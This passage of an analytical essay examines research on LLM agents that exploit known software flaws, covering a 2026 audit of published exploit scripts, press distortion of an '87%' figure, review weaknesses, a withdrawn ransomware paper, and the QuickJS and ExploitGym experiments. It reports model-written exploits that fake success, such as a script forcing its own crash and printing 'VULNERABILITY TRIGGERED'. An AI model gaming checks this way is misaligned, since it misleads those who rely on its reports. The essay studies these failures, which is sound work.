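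The mistake may also have inflated PoCGen's original score. PoCGen reportedly succeeded on about 77% of 559 flaws when it had full vulnerability reports. On the same set, with the corrected checker, PoCEvolve scored 71.7%, which Tran and colleagues describe as an 11.1% improvement over PoCGen. If that improvement is relative, like the others they report, PoCGen scored about 65% this time. The drop of 12 percentage points is roughly 70 flaws. The set contains 90 command injection flaws, so the correction could explain the whole drop. Some of it could also be due to chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run.

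A faulty checker can also hide what a system can do. PoCGen revises a failed exploit up to 30 times but stops as soon as the checker accepts one, so a false success ends the search for a real one. The same happened in PoC-Gym whenever an agent's false PoC passed the first check. The 51 PoCs that missed the flaw therefore don't show that the agent couldn't have exploited it. The runs with traces came closest to testing this, because agents had to try again if they hadn't reached a particular line. But 60% of the traces were invalid, so this was often the wrong line.

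## The 2026 audit of published exploit artifacts

Gezgin and colleagues could rerun FaultLine's PoCs only because its developers had published them. In an audit released in August 2026, a single author checked how often papers on language models and software vulnerabilities have public artifacts, and whether those artifacts work. The auditor preregistered the study, fixing the methods and success criteria before seeing the results. Just over half of the papers had a public artifact, and most of the artifacts in a small sample ran. But in the one collection of exploits that the auditor examined case by case, most of the apparent successes that could be tested also occurred on software with the flaw fixed.

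### From a public link to a confirmed exploit

The audit distinguishes four levels an artifact can reach. An artifact is available if anyone can download it, and runnable if it completes the workflow its developers describe. It produces a signal if a run prints a success message or crashes the target. It is confirmed only if further tests show that the signal came from the specific flaw.

A literature search covering 2023 to 2026, with results screened twice, produced 104 papers. The auditor could reach an artifact for 59 of them (57%) but not for the other 45. The Illinois group was therefore far from alone in not publishing its materials, although some of the 45 papers may have released artifacts whose links no longer work.

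The auditor then tried to run 18 artifacts. Ten completed their workflow unchanged, one did so after repairs to its environment, such as its software dependencies, and seven failed. The success rate was therefore 61%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 39% to 80% because the sample is small. If the 18 are typical, an outsider can run something from about 35% of the papers (0.57 × 0.61).

All three systems that the auditor calls hacking-agent frameworks (PentestGPT, AutoPT and ReaperAI) failed, while CVE-Bench and two other benchmarks of exploitation or hacking, SEC-bench and TermiBench, ran unchanged. The difference may be because benchmark developers expect other people to use their software. The agent failures make claims about autonomous hacking harder to check, since the agent is the part that most needs checking.

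These figures are weak evidence of whether the papers' results are right. An agent that no longer runs may have worked when its developers tested it, and a benchmark can run to completion without anyone reproducing the paper's scores. The auditor then turned to a collection with many individual cases to find out whether published exploits work.

### A collection of 102 generated exploits

Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, describe a system that uses a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to reproduce known flaws. They tested it on 102 CVEs from 2020 to 2025 and reported reproducing 71, or about 70%. Successful reproductions took under four and a half minutes on average, and the average cost was about $0.50 per CVE.

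The system starts from the CVE entry. The model extracts the affected versions, follows the entry's links and searches elsewhere online for vulnerable code or an existing exploit. It then lists the conditions needed for the attack and the expected effect, such as a crash. Next, it designs the containers, writes the exploit and puts everything into one script. If the script fails, the model reads the error messages and revises it, and can repeat this ten times or more.

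A public exploit already existed for 48 of the 71 successes, and the system was designed to look for one, so this is not a test of whether a model can develop an exploit nobody has published. People also helped briefly on seven of the 71 and had to verify the result on four.

Lotfi and colleagues knew the model could fake its results. They repeatedly told it to attack the real vulnerable function, not an imitation, and added a separate step to check that it had. They still warn that the model can "simulate" success and that a person may need to review the code and its tests. In their instructions, they also asked for a control test where feasible, but not for a run on the patched software.

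They published the scripts from both their successes and their failures, without which the auditor could not have examined them.

### Scripts labelled with another CVE

In 58 of the 102 cases, the auditor found a script containing a different CVE identifier from its folder's. The auditor considered this a serious fault that undermines a claimed reproduction before anyone runs the script.

A script whose CVE label doesn't match its attack may target the wrong flaw, or it may target the right flaw under the wrong label. For example, Lotfi and colleagues' system names each container after a CVE, and a wrong number in that name would not affect the attack. To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare what each script does with the description of the flaw.

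The audit's first example of a wrong target seems to be an error of this kind. That example is the script for CVE-2023-25668, a flaw in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. The script, as Lotfi and colleagues print it, calls an operation named QuantizeAndDequantizeV2, which the audit associates with another entry, CVE-2023-25676. But in the official records, MITRE's *CVE-2023-25668* concerns the QuantizeAndDequantize operation, while CVE-2023-25676 is titled *TensorFlow has null dereference on ParallelConcat with XLA* (2023) and so concerns a different operation. The script therefore appears to have had the right target.

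The 58 mismatches show that the collection is carelessly labelled, but they are weak evidence that 58 exploits attack the wrong flaw. The auditor's other tests are much more informative.

### Running the exploit on repaired software

In the patched-version test, a signal that depends on the flaw should disappear once the software is repaired. It persisted in 20 of the 30 cases for which the auditor obtained a result. One of these was CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. According to OpenSSL's advisory (2020), the flaw affected programs that called the function SSL_check_chain() during or after the handshake that sets up an encrypted connection. If the program at the other end sent an invalid or unrecognised signature algorithm, OpenSSL would follow a null pointer, a memory address that leads nowhere, and the calling program could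 crash. The flaw affected versions 1.1.1d to 1.1.1f, and version 1.1.1g fixed it.

A genuine exploit therefore needs a malicious program that opens a connection and sends a bad algorithm. This should crash a victim that runs version 1.1.1f and calls the function, but should not harm one that runs version 1.1.1g.

The script in the collection forced a crash by manipulating a pointer directly, and it included a comment about simulating the vulnerability. It crashed both the vulnerable and the repaired versions of OpenSSL, because the crash came from the script's own invalid operation and had nothing to do with how OpenSSL handles signature algorithms.

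Someone reading only the log from the vulnerable version could easily have missed this, because the advisory also describes a crash caused by a null pointer. Lotfi and colleagues list the case as a success that took six iterations and no human help. The loop may have encouraged the shortcut, because the easiest way for a model to finish revising a script that must produce a crash is to cause one itself.

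A subtler case is CVE-2021-31162, a flaw in the standard library of the programming language Rust. If a certain piece of code fails at the wrong moment, the library releases the same data twice. A valid test has to make that code fail and then check for the double release. The script treated the failure itself as evidence of the flaw, but the failure also occurs on the repaired version.

The script that Lotfi and colleagues published for CVE-2023-25668 has another weakness. It passes an extremely large number to TensorFlow and prints its success message if TensorFlow raises any error that the script can catch. But a patched version may well raise such an error, because a common way to fix this kind of flaw is to reject the bad number. The script could then report success even though the flaw has been fixed. The auditor doesn't list a signal for this CVE, but nine signals in the audit's main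 table come from other TensorFlow cases, and six of those persisted on the patched build.

### Running the exploit with harmless input

A signal can also disappear on the patched build for a reason other than the fix. The new version might have renamed a function the script calls, so the script stops before it prints anything. The auditor therefore ran some exploits on the vulnerable version with harmless input in place of the attack. On the town library's website, the harmless input would be a request for the tester's own loans instead of a stranger's. If the script still reports a break-in, something other than the attack triggered the report.

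The auditor attempted this test on 19 of the signals. Nine disappeared with harmless input, as they should, and seven persisted. The other three gave no result, in two cases because the flaw allowed no meaningful distinction between harmful and harmless input. The audit reports 7 failures out of 19, but 7 out of 16 (44%) is the better figure because it excludes the three tests that gave no result.

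Each test caught mistakes that the other missed. In two cases, the signal disappeared on the patched build but appeared with harmless input. In three others, it disappeared with harmless input but persisted on the patched build.

### How many of the exploits are genuine

The auditor fully confirmed an exploit only if it passed both of these tests and produced the effect specified in advance for that CVE. The audit's main table lists 34 signals, which are grouped below by result, with each counted once.

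| Result | Signals |
|---|---|
| Expected effect, absent on the patched build and with harmless input | 2 |
| Persisted on the patched build | 16 |
| Absent on the patched build, but not the expected effect | 5 |
| Not the expected effect, and no run on a patched build | 2 |
| Expected effect and absent on the patched build, but present with harmless input | 2 |
| Undecided | 7 |

Two signals were therefore confirmed, 25 failed at least one test, and seven remain undecided. One confirmed exploit gets forbidden HTML past bluemonday, a program that cleans up text submitted by users. The other is a cross-site scripting attack on Beego, a framework for building web applications. According to Lotfi and colleagues' list, public exploits already existed for both.

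Of the seven undecided signals, the auditor could not build a patched version for three and did not run one for another three. The seventh, CVE-2025-24015, produced the expected effect, which disappeared on the patched build, but the harmless-input test did not apply. It passed every test that applied, so one could reasonably count it as a third confirmed exploit.

It would be misleading to say that only 2 of the 102 exploits work. Lotfi and colleagues had themselves listed 31 of the cases as failures, including three of the 34 that produced signals in the audit. The audit recorded those 34 signals in 87 runs, but a run without a signal may mean only that an old download has disappeared or that a container no longer builds.

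The result looks quite different depending on which cases one counts:

| Cases counted | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| The whole collection | 2 of 102 (2%) |
| All signals in the main table | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| Signals with a decided outcome | 2 of 27 (7%) |
| Signals with a result on all three tests | 2 of 14 (14%) |

Even the third row is biased against the exploits, because one failed test was enough to reject a signal, while confirmation required results on all three tests. The last row avoids that problem but contains only 14 cases. If all seven undecided signals were genuine, the confirmed share of the 34 would rise to 26%.

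At most 45 of the 71 claimed successes could be genuine by the audit's standard. The main table contains 31 of the 71, of which two were confirmed, 23 failed a test and six are undecided. Another three failed the patched-version test in a pilot round, which the table leaves out. The audit records no signal for the remaining 37. The maximum of 45 counts the two confirmed cases and assumes that all six undecided cases and all 37 without a signal are genuine. The success rate for the collection could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 44%, well below the reported 70%. The range is so wide because most of the cases are untested.

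The upper limit also depends on accepting the auditor's strict standard. Five signals disappeared on the patched build but failed because they did not have the specified effect. Two of these also disappeared with harmless input. Those scripts may well have reached the right flaw and produced a different symptom, such as an error instead of the expected crash, which would make them poor reproductions of the published attacks but not fakes.

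### What the success message is worth

In Lotfi and colleagues' system, each script was supposed to report whether the attack had worked, using the words "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED" for a success. The auditor compared these reports with the results of the patched-version test. In this comparison, a signal counts as genuine if it disappeared on the patched build, whatever the other tests showed.

| | Genuine | Not genuine | Total |
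|---|---|---|---|
| Script announced success | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Script did not announce success | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Of the 10 genuine exploits, six announced success (true positives) and four did not (false negatives). Of the 20 false ones, 11 announced success (false positives) and nine did not (true negatives). The check's sensitivity, the share of genuine exploits it recognised, was therefore 60%, and its specificity, the share of false ones it correctly ruled out, was 45%.

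The message appeared for 60% of the genuine exploits and 55% of the others, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. Of the 30 signals, 10 (33%) were genuine, compared with 6 of the 17 (35%) whose scripts announced success. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the samples are too small to rule out a somewhat better or worse check. The audit's 95% intervals are 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity.

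The specificity of 45% is based only on the runs in the table, which all produced either an announcement or a crash. The table leaves out scripts that failed quietly, even though silence is the correct result when an attack fails. If all 53 runs without a signal were failed attacks, including them would raise the specificity to about 85%. But 11 of the 17 announcements would still be false, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to believe an announcement.

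In the four false negatives, a bad check hid a real success, whereas the earlier dispute was about successes that might be false. In some cases, the flaw crashed the program, but the script still printed that nothing had been triggered. The auditor also describes the script for CVE-2021-44228, the widely exploited flaw in the logging library Log4j, as a working attack that ran code on the target, although the script's check had looked for a marker file that wasn't there. Lotfi and colleagues had listed this case as a failure, so they seem to have understated their result here.

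### Problems with the audit

The audit is a preprint by one person and describes its results as exploratory. Preregistration reduces the temptation to choose criteria that give a striking answer, but the auditor has not yet run the plan's main statistical tests, which require exploits from several papers. All the evidence from patched builds comes from one collection, made with one system that asked a language model to write its own checks. The 67% of signals that persisted on patched builds is therefore not an estimate for the field.

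The 34 signals are also not fully independent. Nine come from TensorFlow, and none of those was confirmed. If GPT-4o tended to write the same faulty check for each, one mistake may have caused several of the failures. The two OpenSSL signals in the main table also persisted on the patched build, as did both OpenSSL cases in the pilot round.

More seriously, some builds labeled as patched may still have been vulnerable. The auditor acknowledges that old operating-system images no longer receive fixes through their package managers, which made it impossible to build patched versions in a small number of cases. If a build labeled as patched used an old package without the fix, a valid exploit would still work on it, and the audit would wrongly count that exploit as a failure.

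Version numbers are unreliable evidence of whether software is vulnerable. Lotfi and colleagues encountered the opposite problem with sudo, a program that lets Linux users run commands with higher privileges. Debian 11's copy had a version number that looked old enough to be vulnerable, but their exploit failed because Debian's developers had added the fix without adopting the new version number. The exploit worked once they built a vulnerable version from the original source code. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by building the software from immediately before and after the commit that fixes the flaw, and checking that the fix is present in the later build.

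The harmless-input test gives some idea of how many failures might be false. Even if a supposedly patched build was never repaired, a real exploit should stop working when its input is harmless. In the main table, 16 signals persisted on patched builds. Five of them also persisted with harmless input, so those failures don't depend on whether the build was patched. Eight did not get the harmless-input test. The other three, CVE-2022-25219, CVE-2022-25235 and CVE-2025-29744, passed it and had the expected effect, so they are the most likely to have failed because the build wasn't actually patched. If all three were genuine, the number of confirmed exploits would rise from two to five. But they may have failed correctly, for instance because they exploited a different weakness that the patch did not address.

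The audit also contains factual errors. Besides assigning the wrong operation to CVE-2023-25676, it describes CVE-2022-22816, one of the four flaws that failed in the pilot round, as a path traversal. OSV's *CVE-2022-22816* (2022), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes it as a buffer over-read in the image library Pillow, where the program reads past the end of a block of memory. The error doesn't overturn the pilot result, because the script's signal persisted on the patched build regardless of the flaw's type, and Lotfi and colleagues had already listed the case as a failure. But an auditor who misunderstands a flaw may specify the wrong effect for it in advance, and 11 of the 34 signals failed on that criterion.

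Lotfi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could fairly say that they warned readers about simulated successes and released everything needed to find them. They could also dispute individual verdicts, starting with the three above. They would find the 70% figure harder to defend, because scripts such as the one for CVE-2020-1967 fail for a reason clearly visible in the code.

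The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust a success message if the exploit has not also been run on patched software, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular rate of false successes. It does not test the results in the Illinois group's April 2024 paper, which people judged by hand, though that paper also reports no runs on patched software.

### The check on CVE-Bench

The auditor also briefly tried to apply the same tests to one of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, the Illinois group's public benchmark of web flaws. The official solution to that task, CVE-2024-2624, ran, but the benchmark's own grading program did not accept the result.

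The solution or the grader could be wrong, or the auditor's set-up could have differed from the developers'. One case isn't enough to tell which, and the auditor says only that the exploit did not reproduce in that environment. If the task can't be solved as released, every agent loses up to 2.5 percentage points on the full benchmark, which would hardly change the published comparisons.

The auditor could not easily try more because the released artifact contained official solutions for only one of the 40 tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that they wrote or reproduced a working exploit for every task, so the other solutions presumably exist but were not released. A sensible reason to withhold them is that published solutions could end up in the training data of the models the benchmark is meant to test.

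But if the reference exploits are private, outsiders can't tell whether the attack is difficult or the environment is broken when no agent solves a task. They also can't run the exploits on patched versions to check that the grader responds to the listed flaw. A confidential review by an artifact committee would help with both problems without making the exploits public.

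## How striking numbers spread and what publication rewards

In April 2024, the Illinois group's GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 disclosed flaws with their descriptions and one without. News sites, a corporate blog and a later academic survey repeated the first result as "87%", and some left out the number of flaws or the second result. Journalists made some of the mistakes, but the group also encouraged a broad reading through its titles and publicity.

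### The 87% figure in the press

In *UIUC Study*, an article for the magazine Campus Technology, Waters (2024) gave the figure with most of the context a reader needs, including that there were 15 flaws, that GPT-4 had the CVE descriptions, and that its success rate fell to 7% without them. But he attributed the result to *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, the February study, which tested agents on purpose-built websites and reported a success rate of 73%. He made the same mistake on the same day in *Generative AI Agents Can Exploit Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2024), a version of the article for another magazine, THE Journal.

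On the technology site TechSpot, Maruccia wrongly says in his headline that GPT-4 can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities "all by itself". He explains in the article that the agent needed detailed public descriptions of the flaws, which should have ruled out the term "zero-day". He leaves out the agent's 7% success rate without those descriptions, the result that best shows how much it depended on them.

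In the comments below the article, a reader pointed out that the paper uses "one-day" throughout. Another reader understated the result, claiming that GPT-4 had only retrieved exploits it had seen in training. The flaws' publication dates rule that out for most of the successes.

Gregory concluded in an article for IBM, *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, that language models are "very effective" at such attacks. The 87% came from a test on 15 vulnerabilities that a university group could recreate, but her headline presents it as a share of all one-day vulnerabilities. The headline also names ChatGPT, a consumer product, although the group ran GPT-4 inside its own agent.

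Gregory later had doubts and wondered how a human professional would have done on the same tasks. On 10 September, Gregory (2024) asked Shanchieh Yang, research director of a cybersecurity institute at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who thought the 87% might be an overstatement. The headline on IBM's site Security Intelligence contained the original claim followed by the question "Is it really that impressive?"

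Axios was more careful from the start. It wrote that "some" language models could create exploits for known flaws, gave the number of flaws, and claimed in its headline only that models were inching closer to hacking on their own. Even "some" overstated the result, because only one of the ten models had succeeded.

Sceptics also simplified the evidence. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* gave useful context by describing the agent's tools and tailored prompt. But if 15 flaws are too few to show that agents can exploit most disclosed vulnerabilities, they are also too few to support that headline. The claim that 71.5% of AI-written proofs of concept were invalid has also circulated with the wrong system named.

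### Citations in research and policy

Researchers often rely on surveys for papers they haven't read, so an omission in a survey can spread to later work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) repeats the 87% figure but omits the number of tasks and the 7% figure. It also calls the flaws in the group's June 2024 study "previously unknown", although they had public CVE entries.

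Chu's rules for selecting papers may partly explain why the survey contains the claim but not the criticism. A paper from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations unless a leading conference had accepted it, and this favours results that are already well known. The rules also exclude position papers without a technical contribution, and Chu acknowledges a bias against industry work that appears in blog posts, so an essay like Rohlf's would probably not have qualified. But the rules don't explain why the survey omits the number of tasks, since the April paper itself gives it.

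Other researchers cited the group more cautiously. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) says the April agent "is claimed to be capable" of exploiting known vulnerabilities. It also gives GPT-4's success rate on common web flaws as around 40%, apparently using the February study's rate per attempt instead of the headline 73%. The per-attempt rate gives a better idea of how reliable the agent was, but a reader would still need to know that the study used only 15 websites.

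Policy documents do not seem to repeat the figure. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* quotes the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, as saying that models can exploit "some cybersecurity vulnerabilities on their own". TechRepublic follows the quotation with a link to its own story with the 87% headline, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the number for part of the official assessment.

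The search for this report found no government document that quotes the 87%, though a longer search might, so we can't tell whether officials would have kept the 7%. Officials did hear about the research in other ways, because Kang told Adams in 2024 that he had spoken to policymakers and congressional staff.

### Nine weaknesses that peer review did not catch

Reporters covered the April paper as a preprint, before any published peer review. Tom's Hardware wrote about it on 17 April and Dark Reading on 18 April, according to Adams, a few days before Rohlf's reply. Peer reviewers might have made the group name its model version or describe how it checked for success. But in *Chasing Shadows*, a December 2025 review, Evertz and colleagues found at least one of nine weaknesses in each of the 72 peer-reviewed papers they examined, so peer review might also have changed little.

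The papers came from eight leading conferences on security and software engineering. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately and then resolved any disagreements. The table counts every paper in which they judged a weakness to be fully, partly or probably present.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Papers affected, of 72 | Share of these that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Readers can't identify the exact model | 62 | 0% |
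| Data leakage | The model may have trained on test material or other data it would not normally have | 47 | 21% |
| Surrogate fallacy | Authors extend findings about some models to others they did not test | 34 | 15% |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model loses part of it | 24 | 42% |
| Prompt sensitivity | Authors use one fixed prompt for all models, or an inadequate one | 23 | 22% |
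| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 9% |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data from the web for tampering | 20 | 0% |
| Inaccurate labels | Authors use labels from a language model without checking them | 15 | 60% |
| Model collapse | Training on text from other models degrades the new model | At least 10 | 0% |

Evertz and colleagues report data leakage in 65% of papers in their main count, which matches the 47 papers above, but later give 57% without explaining the difference. Leakage was clearly present throughout in only 15 papers (21%). The reviewers labeled another 27 "likely present", for example when the test data had been online before the model's training ended.

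The reviewers also had to use their judgement. Their average agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call this solid, but by the usual conventions it is moderate. It is enough to show that the weaknesses are widespread, but less reliable for showing that one is slightly more common than another.

To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues trained the CodeT5+ model to detect vulnerable functions in three public collections of code. They used 60% of each collection for training and 20% for testing. Then they trained more versions, mixing a growing share of the test answers into the training data. The F1 score rose almost in a straight line, and leaking 20% of the test set raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

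This experiment is about finding flaws in code, not exploiting them. Its leak also came through training data, whereas Rohlf suspected that the agent read exploits on the web during the attack. So nobody can use the 0.08–0.11 to correct the 87%.

Some of the 27 papers with "likely" leakage may also have had none. Evertz and colleagues gave four commercial and three open models the first half of each of 100 developers' notes on code changes and 100 functions, all from one of the same collections, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately.

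The most common weakness was the failure to identify the model, and Evertz and colleagues show that the model version can greatly affect results. In a test of detecting hateful posts, gpt-4-0613 caught 82% and gpt-4-0125-preview only 41%. The Illinois group may have used the first version in February and the second in April. But the two candidates for the April study performed almost equally when tested with attempts to trick them into revealing a secret, which succeeded 2.1% of the time against gpt-4-0125-preview and 1.8% against gpt-4-1106-preview. The effect of the version evidently depends on the task, and neither test involved hacking.

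This review did not cover the Illinois preprints, and autonomous exploitation was not one of its six topics. But the April paper would clearly have failed on model ambiguity. Its title also invites the surrogate fallacy, because it makes a claim about "LLM agents" when only the agent running on GPT-4 succeeded.

Evertz and colleagues think the overall rate of discussion was low (15.7%) because many authors were unaware of the problems. The table fits this explanation better than the idea that admitting a weakness makes a paper harder to publish. Naming the model version would have had no downside for the authors, yet none of the 62 papers mentioned its absence, while 42% of papers with truncated inputs discussed the truncation.

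### What the Illinois group had to gain

The group's striking results clearly brought it attention. The university article by Adams quotes alarming coverage of the April paper from four outlets but no criticism, although Rohlf's essay on that paper had come out 11 days earlier. Kang told Adams that the exposure was "partially due to luck", because people with large followings on Twitter had found his work and shared it.

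The titles of the group's three 2024 papers also helped the results spread, because they all use the word "can" to describe what LLM agents do. One success makes "can" literally true, but most people who read that agents can exploit one-day vulnerabilities will assume that they usually succeed. Fang and colleagues could have mentioned the CVE description in the April paper's title, since nearly all of the successes depended on it.

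Funding is another possible influence. Adams reports that Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that supports research on risks from advanced AI, paid for part of the research on hacking websites. A funder worried about dangerous AI might welcome evidence of danger, but it might equally want to know if a danger is remote so that it can spend its money elsewhere.

These are reasons to check the work carefully, but they are weak evidence that anyone distorted it. No public document shows that an incentive shaped the April paper. Stronger evidence would be a draft with a less flattering headline measure, or an experimental plan that the group dropped after seeing the results.

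Some of the group's actions count against the suspicion that it wanted only impressive numbers. It published the 7% result alongside the 87% one, and its April cost comparison between the agent and a human expert was less favorable to the agent than its February one. In 2025, members of the group published much lower scores from CVE-Bench and helped expose errors in that benchmark's grading.

Other choices did favour the group. For example, it used pass at 5 for its headline result, which can reasonably be defended, and it wrote "vulnerabilities" for a single flaw on a live website, which could have been carelessness.

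Many scientists also believe that null results and replications earn less credit than a first demonstration. If that is true of research on hacking agents, it would help explain why nobody has published a full rebuild of the April experiment, but the withheld prompt and the retirement of the models would explain it just as well. Nobody appears to have measured how security conferences treat replications in this field, which could separate the two explanations.

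### What the critics had to gain

The critics' motives also deserve scrutiny. The titles of Rohlf's two essays both begin with "No", and both overstate his arguments. He also believed that language models help defenders far more than attackers and that secrecy about attack tools does harm, which gave him a reason to look for faults in a paper that warns of danger and withholds its prompt. Bazhaniuk, who criticised the paper in The Stack, was an executive at a security company.

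None of this affects whether 11 of the flaws had public exploits, and Rohlf's failure to name them would be a problem whatever his views. He assumed that the authors had acted in good faith and addressed only their experiment and conclusions.

Companies often have a commercial interest in raising alarm. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes how frequently security marketers announce an AI-powered revolution in cybercrime, and argues that AI is not yet fundamentally changing cybercrime. One well-documented case of exaggeration involved a university as well as a security company.

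### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In such attacks, criminals typically encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The claim covered any use of AI by criminals, including phishing emails and faked voices. It did not concern agents that exploit software on their own, so it isn't evidence for or against the Illinois group's results.

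The figure is based on 2,811 recorded attacks, of which Siegel and colleagues attributed 2,272 (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. They list eight of these groups with the number of attacks by each, and the eight numbers add up to 2,272. So they counted every attack by a listed group, apparently without checking whether AI had played any part in it.

The evidence for putting groups on the list was also poor. Four groups, LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks. For these, the list cites only advisories from the US agency CISA, and Socket's *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* points out that the advisories don't mention AI. For Akira, which accounts for another 314 attacks, the list cites a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. Elsewhere, Siegel and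 colleagues present the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as AI-powered, although both spread automatically through ordinary programmed instructions.

The number still spread for months. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* repeated it without criticism. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical". MIT Sloan itself ran a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to The Register's account, excerpted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

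The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then publicly attacked the paper, saying it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group uses AI, and that the claim was untrue of the many groups he monitored. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that incident responders trace attacks to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is better evidence than the paper offered, but his conclusion that generative-AI ransomware "is not a thing" is as categorical as the headlines he was criticising.

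MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. The school announced a revision and does not seem to have conceded that the figure was wrong, though Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* calls this a retraction. Siegel said one of the paper's main points was that "we should find a way to measure" the use of AI in ransomware, which is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places. No revised version seems to have appeared.

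The conflict of interest is easier to see here than at Illinois. Safe Security sells an AI-driven product for managing cyber risk, and the paper urges organisations to adopt AI for that purpose. The MIT programme that issued the paper is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on research, according to Socket, which is itself a security vendor. This doesn't prove that the company's interests produced the 80% figure. But readers can reject the figure without settling the question of motive, because adding up the eight totals shows that it doesn't measure how many attacks used AI. The 87% figure was at least based on attacks that the Illinois researchers had watched an agent carry out, and it was distorted mainly when other people repeated it without the conditions of the test.

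## What later experiments with released materials show

By 2026, some researchers were publishing the kinds of material the Illinois group had withheld. Two projects tested whether an agent that already knows about a flaw can develop a working exploit for it. In January, the security researcher Sean Heelan released the code and results of an experiment on a flaw with no public exploit. In May, a team from universities and AI companies published *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities. In both projects, agents succeeded often enough to show that the strongest models can now do this.

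### One unknown flaw in QuickJS

QuickJS is a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan had used a bug-hunting agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to find a previously unknown flaw in it. He then gave the flaw to agents running on Opus 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and told them to write exploits.

Heelan set six scenarios that differed in their goals and obstacles. The goals included opening a command shell, writing a file and connecting to an attacker's server. The obstacles included protections that make memory flaws harder to exploit, and restrictions such as not letting the agent assume how the program's memory was arranged at the start. Each agent had ten runs, apparently per scenario, with up to 30 million tokens per run. A run that used all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

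GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits, and most scenarios took them less than an hour. The hardest required the agent to write a given text to a given file after Heelan had removed QuickJS's file functions and blocked the usual workarounds. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150.

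A scenario seems to have counted as solved if any run succeeded, so these results are a kind of pass@10, not a success rate per attempt. Heelan's post doesn't include the share of runs that succeeded, but readers should be able to calculate it from the released data.

A program checked each exploit by its effect. To test for a command shell, for example, it listened for a connection on the same machine, ran the exploit, and sent a command that would open the connection if a shell received it. QuickJS can't normally open connections or start other programs, so an exploit that only printed a success message would have failed. The post doesn't mention testing the exploits on a patched version, so it is unclear whether every exploit used the flaw Heelan supplied.

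Heelan published the code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw output. It is unclear whether anyone has since rerun the experiment. The easier check is to run the published exploits against the vulnerable version of QuickJS, which doesn't require the models. Rerunning the agents would also show how reliably they succeed, but this is possible only while Anthropic and OpenAI still offer the same models.

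### What the experiment settles

Rohlf's main objection to the April 2024 study does not apply here, because there was no public exploit for this flaw that the agents could have copied from the web or from memory. They did rely on general knowledge. Heelan says they used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do, and did not defeat any protection in a new way. But they combined known techniques into a working attack on a new flaw, which critics doubted the Illinois group's agent had done.

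The release also addresses the complaint about secrecy, but it makes the experiment less useful for testing later models. A model trained after January 2026 may have the exploits in its training data, so its success on the same flaw would be weaker evidence than GPT-5.2's.

The main remaining weakness is that all six scenarios use one flaw in one program. They show that the agents could get past different obstacles, but they don't establish a success rate for flaws in general. Heelan warns that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox.

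Writing an exploit is also only part of an attack. An agent can try thousands of ideas on its own copy of QuickJS and use only the one that works, but inside someone else's network, a single wrong move may alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan thinks his experiment reveals less about working inside a network. He urges AI companies to test their models on unknown flaws in hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish how many tokens they used even if the models produced no exploits.

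### ExploitGym's 898 tasks

*ExploitGym* covers many more targets. It has 520 tasks from 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and 193 from the Linux kernel. All the flaws are public and patched. For each task, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have.

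An attempt must pass two checks. First, the agent must submit a flag, a newly generated secret string that it should be able to read only by running such code. Then a second AI agent reads the log of the run and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. It rejects exploits that used an easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

The table shows the results with one attempt per task and a two-hour limit. The researchers first ran the tasks with standard protections off, then reran the successful ones with the protections on.

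| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of 898 tasks | Successes with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
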